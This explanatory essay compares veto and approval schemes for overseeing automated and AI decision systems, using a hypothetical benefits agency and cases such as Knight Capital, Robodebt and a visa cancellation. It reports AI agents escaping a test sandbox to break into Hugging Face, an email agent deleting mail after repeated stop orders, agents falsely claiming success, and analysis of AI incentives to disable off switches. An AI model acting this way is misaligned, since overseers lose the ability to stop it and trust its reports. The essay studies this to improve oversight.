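If the officers let through 46% of the 332 flagged mistakes, as Yan's participants did with the overreach that automated review had referred to them, about 153 more wrong decisions would take effect. The officers should do better, because they would have 43 minutes and a written reason for each flag. Anthropic's design reduces the number of requests for human review, because the agent normally has to look for a safer way to continue after a block. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if no user is present.

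Users and organisations also control the limits by telling the reviewer which services to trust and which actions to block. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to take them must switch to another mode or run the command personally. But Yan's participants mostly avoided setting firm rules when they had the chance. An agency would have to make its managers commit to some, such as never ending a payment while the claimant's address differs from the one on the wage record.

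A user's opening instructions also matter more than before, because the reviewer treats them as permission. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not expect it to overwrite the project's history. If the user had to approve each step, they could at least have refused that one when it came up.

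The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test still got past it. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's results, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This control doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, a benefits system without access to the payment files can't end a payment, even if every reviewer misses the error.

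Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment measured how well testers reviewed under ordinary conditions, and the company has said that automated review does not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. An agency can follow the same advice by reserving human approval for the endings and refusals that its officers have time to examine.

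People give up approval of every decision that automated review doesn't flag. They can still stop the system, change its limits, reverse what it has done, and test the automated reviewer with planted mistakes. But in the benefits example, nobody reads 39,510 of the day's 40,000 decisions before they take effect, and the agency should not tell those claimants that an officer approved the decisions.

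## Can a veto holder notice a bad decision in time?

When decisions take effect without approval, the damage from a mistake depends on how quickly people notice it and decide to act, and on how quickly the system then stops.

### Harm and delay

If a faulty system does harm at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose a software update at the benefits agency leaves the system matching wage records by name and date of birth alone. As a result, 240 of its 2,000 daily refusals are wrong, or ten an hour around the clock. Once somebody notices the fault, a manager takes an hour to decide to stop the system, and technicians take another half an hour to stop it. If somebody notices after one hour, the system makes 25 wrong refusals before it stops (10 × 2.5). If nobody notices for thirty days, it makes 7,215 (10 × 721.5).

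The agency's 24-hour hold makes the difference larger. After the quick discovery, all 25 refusals are still on hold, and officers can cancel every one, provided that switching off the system also freezes the queue. If discovery takes thirty days, the hold covers only the last 240 wrong refusals, and the other 6,975 letters have already gone out.

A faster off switch would hardly help after the slow discovery. If the manager could decide and halt the system instantly, the system would make 15 fewer wrong refusals in both cases. That is 60% of the total after the quick discovery, but only 0.2% after the slow one.

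The harm may also grow faster than the delay. If other offices copy the wrong wages into their records, the same fault affects more people each day. If the harm done each day rises at a constant rate from zero, doubling the delay quadruples the total harm. Each refused claimant is also worse off after two months without money than after a week.

The agency can notice mistakes sooner by choosing which decisions to check. Suppose its four sampling officers check 60 of the day's 40,000 decisions at random, spending half an hour on each and catching 90% of the mistakes in them. They would have about a 28% chance of finding one of these wrong refusals on any given day, so finding one would take three or four days on average. If they checked 60 refusals instead, they would have a 99.9% chance of finding one on the first day, with no extra staff, but they would miss mistakes in payments.

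However, an officer who finds one wrong wage record may not have noticed the faulty rule. If the officer treats the error as an isolated mistake and corrects the file, the system keeps making ten wrong refusals an hour.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

People who approve decisions also have to notice mistakes, and even experienced people can miss them. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. The cockpit automation proposed actions, which the pilots could refuse.

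Every scenario contained a conflict. Either the controller's instruction included incompatible goals, or the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the wrong action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the conflict came from the automation.

The benefits agency's fault is of that second kind, since the income limit is clear but the software applies it to another woman's wages.

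Time pressure explains some of the pilots' misses, but the rarity of errors can't, since the pilots met a conflict in every scenario. An aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks, so waiting is risky even when the system needs the pilot's approval. A benefits officer can usually leave a doubtful refusal until the next day, which makes approval safer in an office than in a cockpit.

Olson and Sarter varied the time pressure, the type of conflict and the display, but the pilots worked under management by consent throughout. The experiment shows how approval can fail, but not whether the same pilots would have done better or worse with a veto. Cockpit displays from 2001 differ from the screens on which people now supervise AI agents, so the size of the effect may not be the same for those people.

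A veto holder must also decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene: The Dilemma of Management by Exception*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and turn the air traffic controller into a manager of exceptions. They taught the rules of the planned system to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, and used an experiment to explore the mental work that the controller's new role would involve. The dilemma is that a controller who steps in early may override a crew that was about to solve the problem itself, while one who waits for clearer evidence has less time to act on it.

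The benefits manager has the same dilemma. If refusals rise by about 14% after an update, the software may be faulty, or more people who don't qualify may have applied. Stopping the whole system at once would delay tens of thousands of correct payments. Waiting a week for better evidence would allow up to 1,680 more wrong refusals if the software is at fault. The manager can make an early stop less disruptive by pausing only the refusals, so that payments continue while officers examine a few dozen files.

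### Watching an AI agent at work

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing AI agents. In the study, 48 people supervised agents that were using live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

Strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct it once it was visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan, but people using those strategies did not show equally strong gains in stopping such actions as they happened. According to participants' accounts, intervention depended partly on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that called for their judgement.

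This is evidence against relying on a veto during the agent's work, because people who had the controls and could see the action sometimes still didn't step in. It is also some evidence for having people approve the agent's plan beforehand. But 48 participants is a small sample for comparing four strategies, so the study could have missed moderate differences in how well people intervened. Because it used current agents, it is more relevant to today's office software than the cockpit experiment is, but it was too short to show what people do after months of use.

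Watching an agent closely also takes effort. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents that met manipulative web designs, which steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. Human overseers helped the agents avoid these designs, but the work demanded their attention. If an agent clicks every second or two, even a person watching the whole time has almost no chance to veto a particular click.

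Many users don't watch the agent work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of software practitioners said they checked the result once the agent had finished. That can work well if the result is a draft that nobody has used yet. If the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, the user can only try to reverse it. One practitioner interviewed also recalled that the agent's reasoning disappeared when the final answer came, and another found the history of its operations hard to validate.

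A user who checks afterwards also can't rely on the agent to report that it failed. In the tests for *CURA* (2026), a system that raises alarms from outside the agent, 90% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming success, and none ended with it declaring failure. A check before the work began did better at spotting impossible tasks, refusing 20 of 27 without refusing any feasible ones.

Better displays can save time without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for finding an agent's errors. It cut the time people took but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Saving time helps a veto holder when the window is short and the error is easy to recognise, but not when they would have misjudged the error anyway.

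Users' reports give an incomplete picture of how noticeable failures are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who merely thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can also only report the failures they noticed, so those who have "never experienced" one may include some who missed it. Similarly, if the benefits agency asked its officers how many wrong refusals they had overlooked, the count would be too low because officers could not report the ones they still hadn't noticed.

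### The Patriot shootings

When the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, most of the harm came in an instant. In such cases, whether a veto saves the aircraft depends on whether the operator can notice the mistake, decide and block the launch in the time the system allows.

Sharkey blames the demand for a fast veto. An approval rule would have saved the crews if the operators ran out of time to veto, but not if they looked at the screen, believed that an enemy missile was coming and agreed with the system.

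Requiring approval is also much riskier here than in an office. When the target really is an incoming missile, an operator who hesitates may let it hit the people the system is there to protect. A longer veto window carries the same risk. Better information before the deadline would help under either rule. For example, a reliable signal that identifies a friendly aircraft would shorten the time an operator needs to notice a mistake.

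Commanders can also halt automatic fire after a mistaken shooting until they understand the cause. This can protect the next crew, but it comes too late for the first and leaves troops less protected during the halt.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, had about 45 minutes to limit its losses on the morning of 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

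Knight used an automated router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The old software on that server no longer tracked whether it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

| Time | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
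| From 27 July | One of eight servers lacked the new software | Nobody checked the technician's work |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | Automatic e-mails named the router and an error, 97 of them before the market opened | Staff generally didn't read messages of this type |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and senior staff saw large positions building up in one account | Technicians looked for the cause while trading continued |
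| During the next 45 minutes | The orders continued | Technicians removed the new software from the seven correct servers, which made the problem worse |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight had traded more than 397 million shares | Knight stopped the orders |

Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss might have been even smaller, because the technicians had not yet spread the fault to the other servers.

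Knight received the first warning message 89 minutes before the market opened, which was probably enough time to keep the faulty server out of the market. The messages went to a group of employees, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. In practice, its chance to veto therefore began only when someone saw the positions at 9:30, after the losses had started.

Most of the remaining delay came after people had noticed the problem. Senior staff saw it when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, and its reports fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to find the cause and fix it during live trading. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

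A person can stop a system without knowing why it is failing. If Knight had disconnected the router before looking for the fault, it would have lost little more than some business while it looked. Knight could also have used software to detect the problem. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not linked the limit to any automatic control. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If they had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A limit that low might have caused false alarms, since the account also held positions from other sources, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders within a minute and a half if it had been linked to an automatic control.

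No human could have approved the trades one by one, because there were about 1,500 a second. But it would have been practical for a human to approve the software installation. The SEC found that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. One technician would have had days to compare eight machines. In this case approval would probably have worked better than a veto, as long as it applied to the installation that led to the trades.

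Knight had an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly how it would catch erroneous orders from another system. A benefits agency makes the same mistake on a smaller scale when it corrects one wrong wage record and leaves the matching rule unchanged.

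### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had weeks to notice a problem, compared with minutes for Knight. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses, and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the date of Hugging Face's announcement, which both companies give.

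| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent gain internet access that it was not supposed to have |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found a serious breach of an internal service and took the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
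| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began to contain them |
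| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The dates of OpenAI's response come largely from its own account. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

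OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended. OpenAI's power to stop its agents therefore did not shorten the intrusion, but it did limit further damage, since agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that spread over a weekend and that the company detected with the help of AI models that sort security signals. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The victim raised the alarm first, as a refused claimant might at the benefits agency. But Hugging Face couldn't tell whose AI agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own. When OpenAI asked on 17 July whether it had been affected, both companies were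 looking at parts of the same event. They realised this three days later, when they compared their findings.

The longer record shows that people had trouble deciding what to do, as well as noticing problems. Responders traced the alert on 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion, to a particular test. They apparently could have stopped the test, but advised against stopping it. A week later, OpenAI took a service offline, but it resumed testing after two days, and the agents reached the internet again the next day, 8 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

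Stopping the test on 27 June might have prevented the intrusion, but only if OpenAI had kept it stopped until it had closed every route out. The agents later got out through a previously unknown weakness, so a short pause might not have been enough.

An approval rule probably would not have done better. A person could not have approved everything the agents did. Hugging Face's record of the attack has more than 17,000 events. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 142 hours, and the record leaves out what the agents did elsewhere. An agent that evades its restrictions also might not wait for approval.

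Requiring approval for the restart on 7 July would have been more practical. A senior manager could have refused until someone explained what the agents had been doing. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time. A manager with no better information would probably have approved the restart. Approval would have been useful only if the manager had been required to get that explanation first.

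Automated review might have helped people notice sooner. The agents in these tests ran without the automated safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do with fewer limits. That is a sensible reason to let a test agent act freely inside an isolated system, but it does little to justify omitting an automatic alarm that detects when the agent leaves that system, since an alarm need not interfere with the measurement.

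### When a veto window is long enough

A primer from the Social Science Research Council, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that intervention is meaningful only if people can act before a small departure becomes a serious failure. By that standard, the benefits agency's 24-hour hold controls only the bad decisions that officers can find, judge and block before it ends.

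The agency can measure this with a seeded test that also records when officers act. Suppose it plants 100 wrong refusals among the real ones. Officers open 60, recognise 54 as wrong, and block 40 before the hold ends. The veto's catch rate is 40%, and the other 60 letters would go out if these were real claims. If the same officers worked at the same pace under approval, only the six they misjudged would go out. They would still refuse to approve the 14 they recognised after the hold would have ended, and the 40 they never opened would wait.

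Doubling the hold to 48 hours might allow the 14 late blocks to come in time. Of the 240 people who would be wrongly refused each day, that would spare about 34, while 1,760 people who don't qualify would learn of their refusal a day later. That looks worthwhile. For payments, an extra day would leave tens of thousands of people waiting for money they are owed, so the agency shouldn't use the longer hold there.

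A longer hold won't help with the six refusals that officers read and misjudged. It will help with the 40 they never opened only if they have spare time on the second day. If new files arrive as fast as officers can read them, a longer hold only lengthens the queue. To catch those 40, the agency needs more staff, an approval rule or a better way to choose which files to open.

The agency should also count only working hours toward the hold. If its officers go home at five on Friday, a refusal made that evening takes effect on Saturday before anyone has seen it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A benefits agency could get the same protection more cheaply by pausing the hold over the weekend.

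The agency should set the length of the hold by the slow cases rather than the average. If officers take 16 hours on average to block a wrong refusal, the slowest quarter of blocks may still take 30 hours, which is too late for a 24-hour hold. The agency could, for instance, make the hold long enough that 95% of the blocks in its seeded tests arrive in time.

Some work, such as high-speed trading, moves too fast for a veto holder to notice a bad decision in time. An organisation can then let the system run freely until a warning measure passes a set limit, when the system pauses unless a person approves continuing. Under this rule, Knight's router would have stopped when the market opened, and its staff would have had to justify switching it back on. At OpenAI, the alert of 27 June would have halted the test, although the staff who advised that it could continue might have approved a restart.

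The benefits agency could use such a rule to pause all refusals if wrong matches turned up in three of the day's sampled files, while payments continued. The officers could notice the fault on the first day, and the manager would no longer need an hour to decide. The rule can still fail if the limit is too high or the sample misses the fault. If the limit is too low, officers will face so many pauses that they start approving restarts without looking. Such a rule also doesn't suit a missile defence, where a pause at the first sign of doubt may itself lead to deaths.

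## Does a stop or reversal still take effect?

Even when an overseer notices a fault in time and decides to act, the intervention works only if the system halts, someone can undo the harm it has already done, and the institution can manage without the system for a while.

### The off-switch game

Unlike a benefits system that applies fixed rules, an AI system that plans ahead to reach a goal may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a system does better by leaving the switch alone.

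In their model, a robot is considering a single action. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. It can also switch itself off. Its designers gave it the aim of benefiting the human, but it isn't sure whether this action would. The human knows whether it would, but can't write her preferences down completely in advance.

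Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the robot defers to a human who never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

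Real people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers any rate of human error. If the human wrongly blocks good actions and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring is worth more than 1 only if e, the human's error rate, is below 6/13, or about 46%, so almost any human who does better than a coin toss is worth waiting for. But if the robot puts the probabilities at 0.98 and 0.02, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e. The limit on e then falls to about 4%, and a human who is right 19 times out of 20 is no longer reliable enough.

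Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot may bypass a person it should defer to. If it puts the probability that its action is good at 0.98 when the true probability is 0.7, it will bypass a human who errs 5% of the time, even though the expected value of deferring to her is 6.35 and that of acting at once is only 1.

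Whether the robot gains by deferring also depends on the kind of mistake its overseer makes. If a veto holder's only mistake is to overlook a share m of the bad actions, deferring is worth 7 − 6m, which is more than 1 unless they overlook every one. If an overseer under approval leaves a share k of the good proposals unanswered, deferring is worth 9.8 × (1 − k) to the confident robot, which beats acting at once only if k is below about 4%. In this model, inattention under a veto never gives the robot a reason to evade its overseer, but a slow approval queue can. This is a point in favour of a veto wherever a system could get around its overseer, although designers can also try to prevent that.

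### What the game assumes

"The Off-Switch Game" models a single decision in which the robot loses nothing by waiting for the human's answer. That answer is also the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working also depends on it treating the human's choice as evidence about the action. If it treats her as a random hazard, like lightning, it has no reason to do so.

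Designers can make a robot defer more by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this also makes it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company that sells AI agents therefore has a commercial reason to make them confident, and that confidence makes them harder to correct.

The game shows the reasons a goal-directed system would have, but not how any existing system behaves. In some published experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though the settings were artificial.

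In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a different approach, which is to make a system indifferent to being switched off by giving shutdown and continued operation the same value in its calculations. Such a system would accept a mistaken stop as readily as a justified one, so the institution has to be careful about who can press the button. Indifference also gives the system no reason to keep the button working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

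Wängberg and colleagues list two more designs. One keeps the system from learning that anyone could stop it. The other makes it prefer being off, so that it shuts itself down as soon as it can do damage. Neither would be easy to combine with useful office work. An institution can avoid relying on the system's incentives if it controls the power supply or the access to payment files and the system can't reach those controls.

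### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 an AI agent kept working after its user told it several times to stop. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary to make room. According to Yue's post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost her instruction to wait in the process.

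The agent began deleting email in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capital letters, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to continue until everything old was gone. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise existed only as text in the conversation, so the software could lose it the same way.

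Yue's apparent power of approval was only an instruction that the model was supposed to follow. An enforced limit works outside the model, so it holds whatever the model does. If the agent's login had let it read email but not delete any, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Yan draws the same distinction from this incident and built a program that checks an agent's tool requests against the user's rules before passing them on. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest, and if it can't classify a tool with confidence, it asks the user.

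Such a program can make mistakes too. An AI model classifies each tool from its description, and in a test on 100 new tools, many chosen to be difficult, its main label matched the human one 90% of the time. A tool with a misleading description might get past it. The model also classifies the tool as a whole rather than each command. OpenClaw was typing commands into a terminal, which can do almost anything on a computer, so a rule about deleting might not have applied. Withholding the permission to delete is cruder but harder to get around.

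The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its run of commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Yue sent them through the same channel as her ordinary requests, but she needed a way to end the program directly.

### Halting in a safe state

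A stop also has to halt whatever the system has already started. If a manager switches off the benefits system at noon, the printing firm may still have the morning's refusal letters, and the bank may already have the payment file. An AI agent may have started other agents that keep running after it stops.

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to include a stop button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state". These rules have been delayed and will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that AI agents can meet this requirement. They argue that somebody must specify in advance which events should trigger a kill switch, and that this will often be impossible for an agent that works in new situations. They add that there may be no safe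 earlier state to restore once an agent has done something irreversible.

Their first objection is strong against automatic triggers but weaker against a person with a stop button, because Yue could see that something was wrong without having defined it beforehand. The second objection applies to both. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave things worse than letting it finish, for example if it has closed a claimant's old record but not yet opened the new one.

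Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the duties the Act assigns. Providers must design for oversight and tell the organisations that use their systems what measures to take. Those organisations must assign competent people to oversee the system and suspend it if certain risks arise, but the Act doesn't clearly require them to put the provider's measures in place. An agency could therefore buy a system with a good stop button and never arrange for the printing firm to hold its letters.

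### Robodebt and the search for the people affected

Decisions made before a stop still stand, and there can be many of them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency Centrelink used automation to calculate debts that people supposedly owed it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021), errors in the method led to wrong or inflated debts for more than 450,000 people, and there were reports of suicide among those affected. In *Amato v Commonwealth*, the Federal Court made consent orders declaring the automated decisions irrational and therefore unlawful.

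A court's declaration in one case doesn't identify everyone else affected. If the hypothetical benefits agency had to reopen 450,000 files at half an hour each, the work would take 225,000 hours. Its 50 officers, each working seven hours a day on nothing else, would need about 643 working days, or more than two and a half years.

The agency can move much faster if the method itself is at fault. It can list every decision that the method produced, suspend them all at once, and then work out who did owe something. It needs a record of the data, the rule and the software version behind each decision to do this. An agency that kept only the outcome would have to reopen the files one by one.

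The agency could also wait for people to apply for a correction, but some never would. The agency is far better able to find everyone affected, because it has a list of them and each person has only their own letter.

Repayment then returns the money, and interest may cover what somebody paid on a loan in the meantime, but neither restores a lost job or home or helps a person who has died. AUSPUBLAW adds that the errors reduced public trust in computer-supported decisions generally, which could make people doubt the correct ones too.

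### Replacing a computer's decision

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions that the Minister could make. It was inserted in 2001, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. Under the text quoted by Migration Alliance (2014), such a decision counts as the Minister's own, so the Minister is responsible for it without having seen it. The Act also includes a power to replace a computer's decision with another.

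A separate power of this kind is useful because officials may otherwise believe they can't reopen a decision they have made. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a case in which the Department of Home Affairs said it couldn't reopen a decision. One division of a tribunal had overturned the refusal of a protection visa to a man the Ombudsman calls Mr D and sent his application back to the department. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction over him, because the first had already decided his case. The department recorded this finding but not the reason for it, and in October 2023 that entry automatically cancelled the bridging visa Mr D held while he waited.

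Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told Mr D to apply again, then wrongly rejected his application as invalid. It rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. In replies to his complaints, the department said that it couldn't review a decision once made and that he should stop making fresh complaints about the matter. It granted the visa on his third application. By then he had lost his work because of the cancellation, and his family had been without income for over two months.

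The power to reverse the cancellation did little to help Mr D because nobody used it. The department had all the information it needed, and the Ombudsman concluded that the department should have checked and revoked the cancellation itself. Staff instead treated the computer's cancellation as a fact that the new application had to overcome. After correcting the visa, the department neither apologised to Mr D nor told him about a government scheme that compensates people for defective administration. It has since agreed to do both.

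The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), written for officials who commission Australian laws, says that a law allowing automated decisions is expected to let the person in charge substitute their own decision if satisfied that the system's was not the "correct or preferable one". It also says officials should consider whether that person should be required to consider using this power when an applicant asks. Such a requirement could have forced somebody to open Mr D's file after his lawyer's first request.

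The guidance also raised the question of a time limit. A limit would protect people from losing a visa or benefit years after getting it, but it would also deny a remedy to people harmed by a fault that took years to emerge. A law could avoid this by applying the limit only to changes that leave a person worse off. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which replaced this version in March, still calls for safeguards but no longer describes them. It directs officials to the Attorney-General's Department for the current requirements.

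Without a working power of this kind, people have to appeal, which can take far longer. The Australian senator Paul Scarr, in *Senate Speech*, said the average wait for a student-visa appeal was 66 weeks. Applicants hold bridging visas during that time, so a late reversal can still help them. A benefits agency could likewise keep paying people who appeal against losing a benefit until it has decided their appeals. But this also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal. Scarr complained that the number of people on bridging visas of all kinds had grown from 180,000 in June 2019 to 402,000.

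### When an agency can't afford to stop

A manager may have a working stop button and still not dare to press it. Suppose the benefits system also pays everyone who already receives a benefit. Switching it off would leave people across the country without rent money, and they would know by the next morning whom to blame. The 240 people a faulty update wrongly refuses each day are much less visible. The team that maintains the system also knows that the manager is unlikely to stop it, so the threat of a stop gives the team little reason to test the next update.

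InnovationAus' *Senate sounds warning after ministers add new robo-powers* reports that Australian agencies paused their use of automation after a Royal Commission examined Robodebt. This suggests that agencies can sometimes stop using automation, at least after a scandal. Meanwhile, a Senate committee was questioning two new legal instruments that allowed automated decisions in immigration and biosecurity. A pause is easier where staff can still do the work by hand or the work can wait.

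If the benefits agency stopped its system for five days and its 50 officers decided claims by hand at ten minutes each, 37,900 claims would go undecided each day, leaving a backlog of 189,500. The repaired system would need another nine and a half days to catch up if it could decide 60,000 claims a day. If it could only keep pace with new claims, it would never clear the backlog.

### Partial stops and a fallback

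A stop causes much less disruption when a manager can limit it to one kind of decision. The last row of the table assumes that 300 refusals a day are based on a wage record whose address differs from the claimant's, and that these include all 240 wrong refusals.

| What the manager stops | Decisions held up each day | Other decisions held up for each wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 40,000 | About 166 |
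| All refusals | 2,000 | About 7 |
| Refusals where the addresses differ | 300 | 0.25 |

Stopping the whole system makes sense only if one wrong refusal is worse than delaying 166 other decisions, many of them payments. Stopping all refusals is far easier to justify, because most of the delayed decisions are letters telling people they don't qualify. In the third case, about seven officers could decide the held claims by hand the same day, and the woman with the wrong wage record would get her money. If no officers were available to decide the claims, a stop would spare her the refusal but leave her waiting.

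The manager needs to know more to order a narrower stop. A jump in refusals is enough reason to stop all of them, but the manager cannot choose the third row until someone has found the address problem. The manager can start with the second row and narrow the stop once officers have examined some files. For this to work, engineers have to give each kind of decision its own switch beforehand. They also have to check what the stopped and continuing parts of the system share, because a faulty match that causes wrong refusals could also put wrong amounts into the payments that continue.

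During a stop, the agency needs a way to keep paying people already on benefits without the system. The simplest is to repeat each person's last payment until the system is working again. This serves as the safe state that the AI Act's stop button requires. Nobody would lose their income because of the stop, but the agency would overpay people whose benefit should have ended. If the system normally ends 1,000 people's payments a day and one in 20 of those decisions is a mistake, the number of people overpaid would grow by about 950 each day. The agency may recover part of that money later.

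New claimants have no last payment to repeat, and the agency can't afford to keep hundreds of extra officers in reserve to decide all their claims by hand. Instead, its 50 officers could decide the 2,100 most urgent claims each day, such as those from people about to lose their homes, and the agency could pay a small provisional amount on the rest.

Returning to the previous version of the software takes even less work if an update caused the fault. But Knight Capital's technicians increased the firm's losses by doing this on seven servers that had been working correctly. The agency would have to keep the old version ready and test it on a few hundred recent claims, including some of the wrongly refused ones, before using it to decide claims.

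## Why a veto that is never used may stop working

Suppose the benefits agency's officers have held a veto for years but have not blocked a single refusal in the past twelve months. The log would look the same whether the system's decisions were all good, the team that builds the system had learned what officers object to and removed it beforehand, or the officers had stopped checking.

### Anticipated reactions

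The political scientist Carl Friedrich used the phrase "anticipated reactions" for the influence that arises when people adjust what they do to the response they expect from someone with power over them. In one of his examples, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could recall only one occasion on which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy, a dispute over Venezuela. But Friedrich pointed out that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible steps. They seldom had to reverse a policy because they had already avoided the ones that would cause trouble.

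Under Friedrich's rule, however, an observer can infer influence from silence only after finding at least one reversal and tracing it to the group in question. If a block three years ago made the team at the benefits agency rewrite its software, that would be some evidence that the veto still influences the team. That evidence weakens as the people who remember the block leave.

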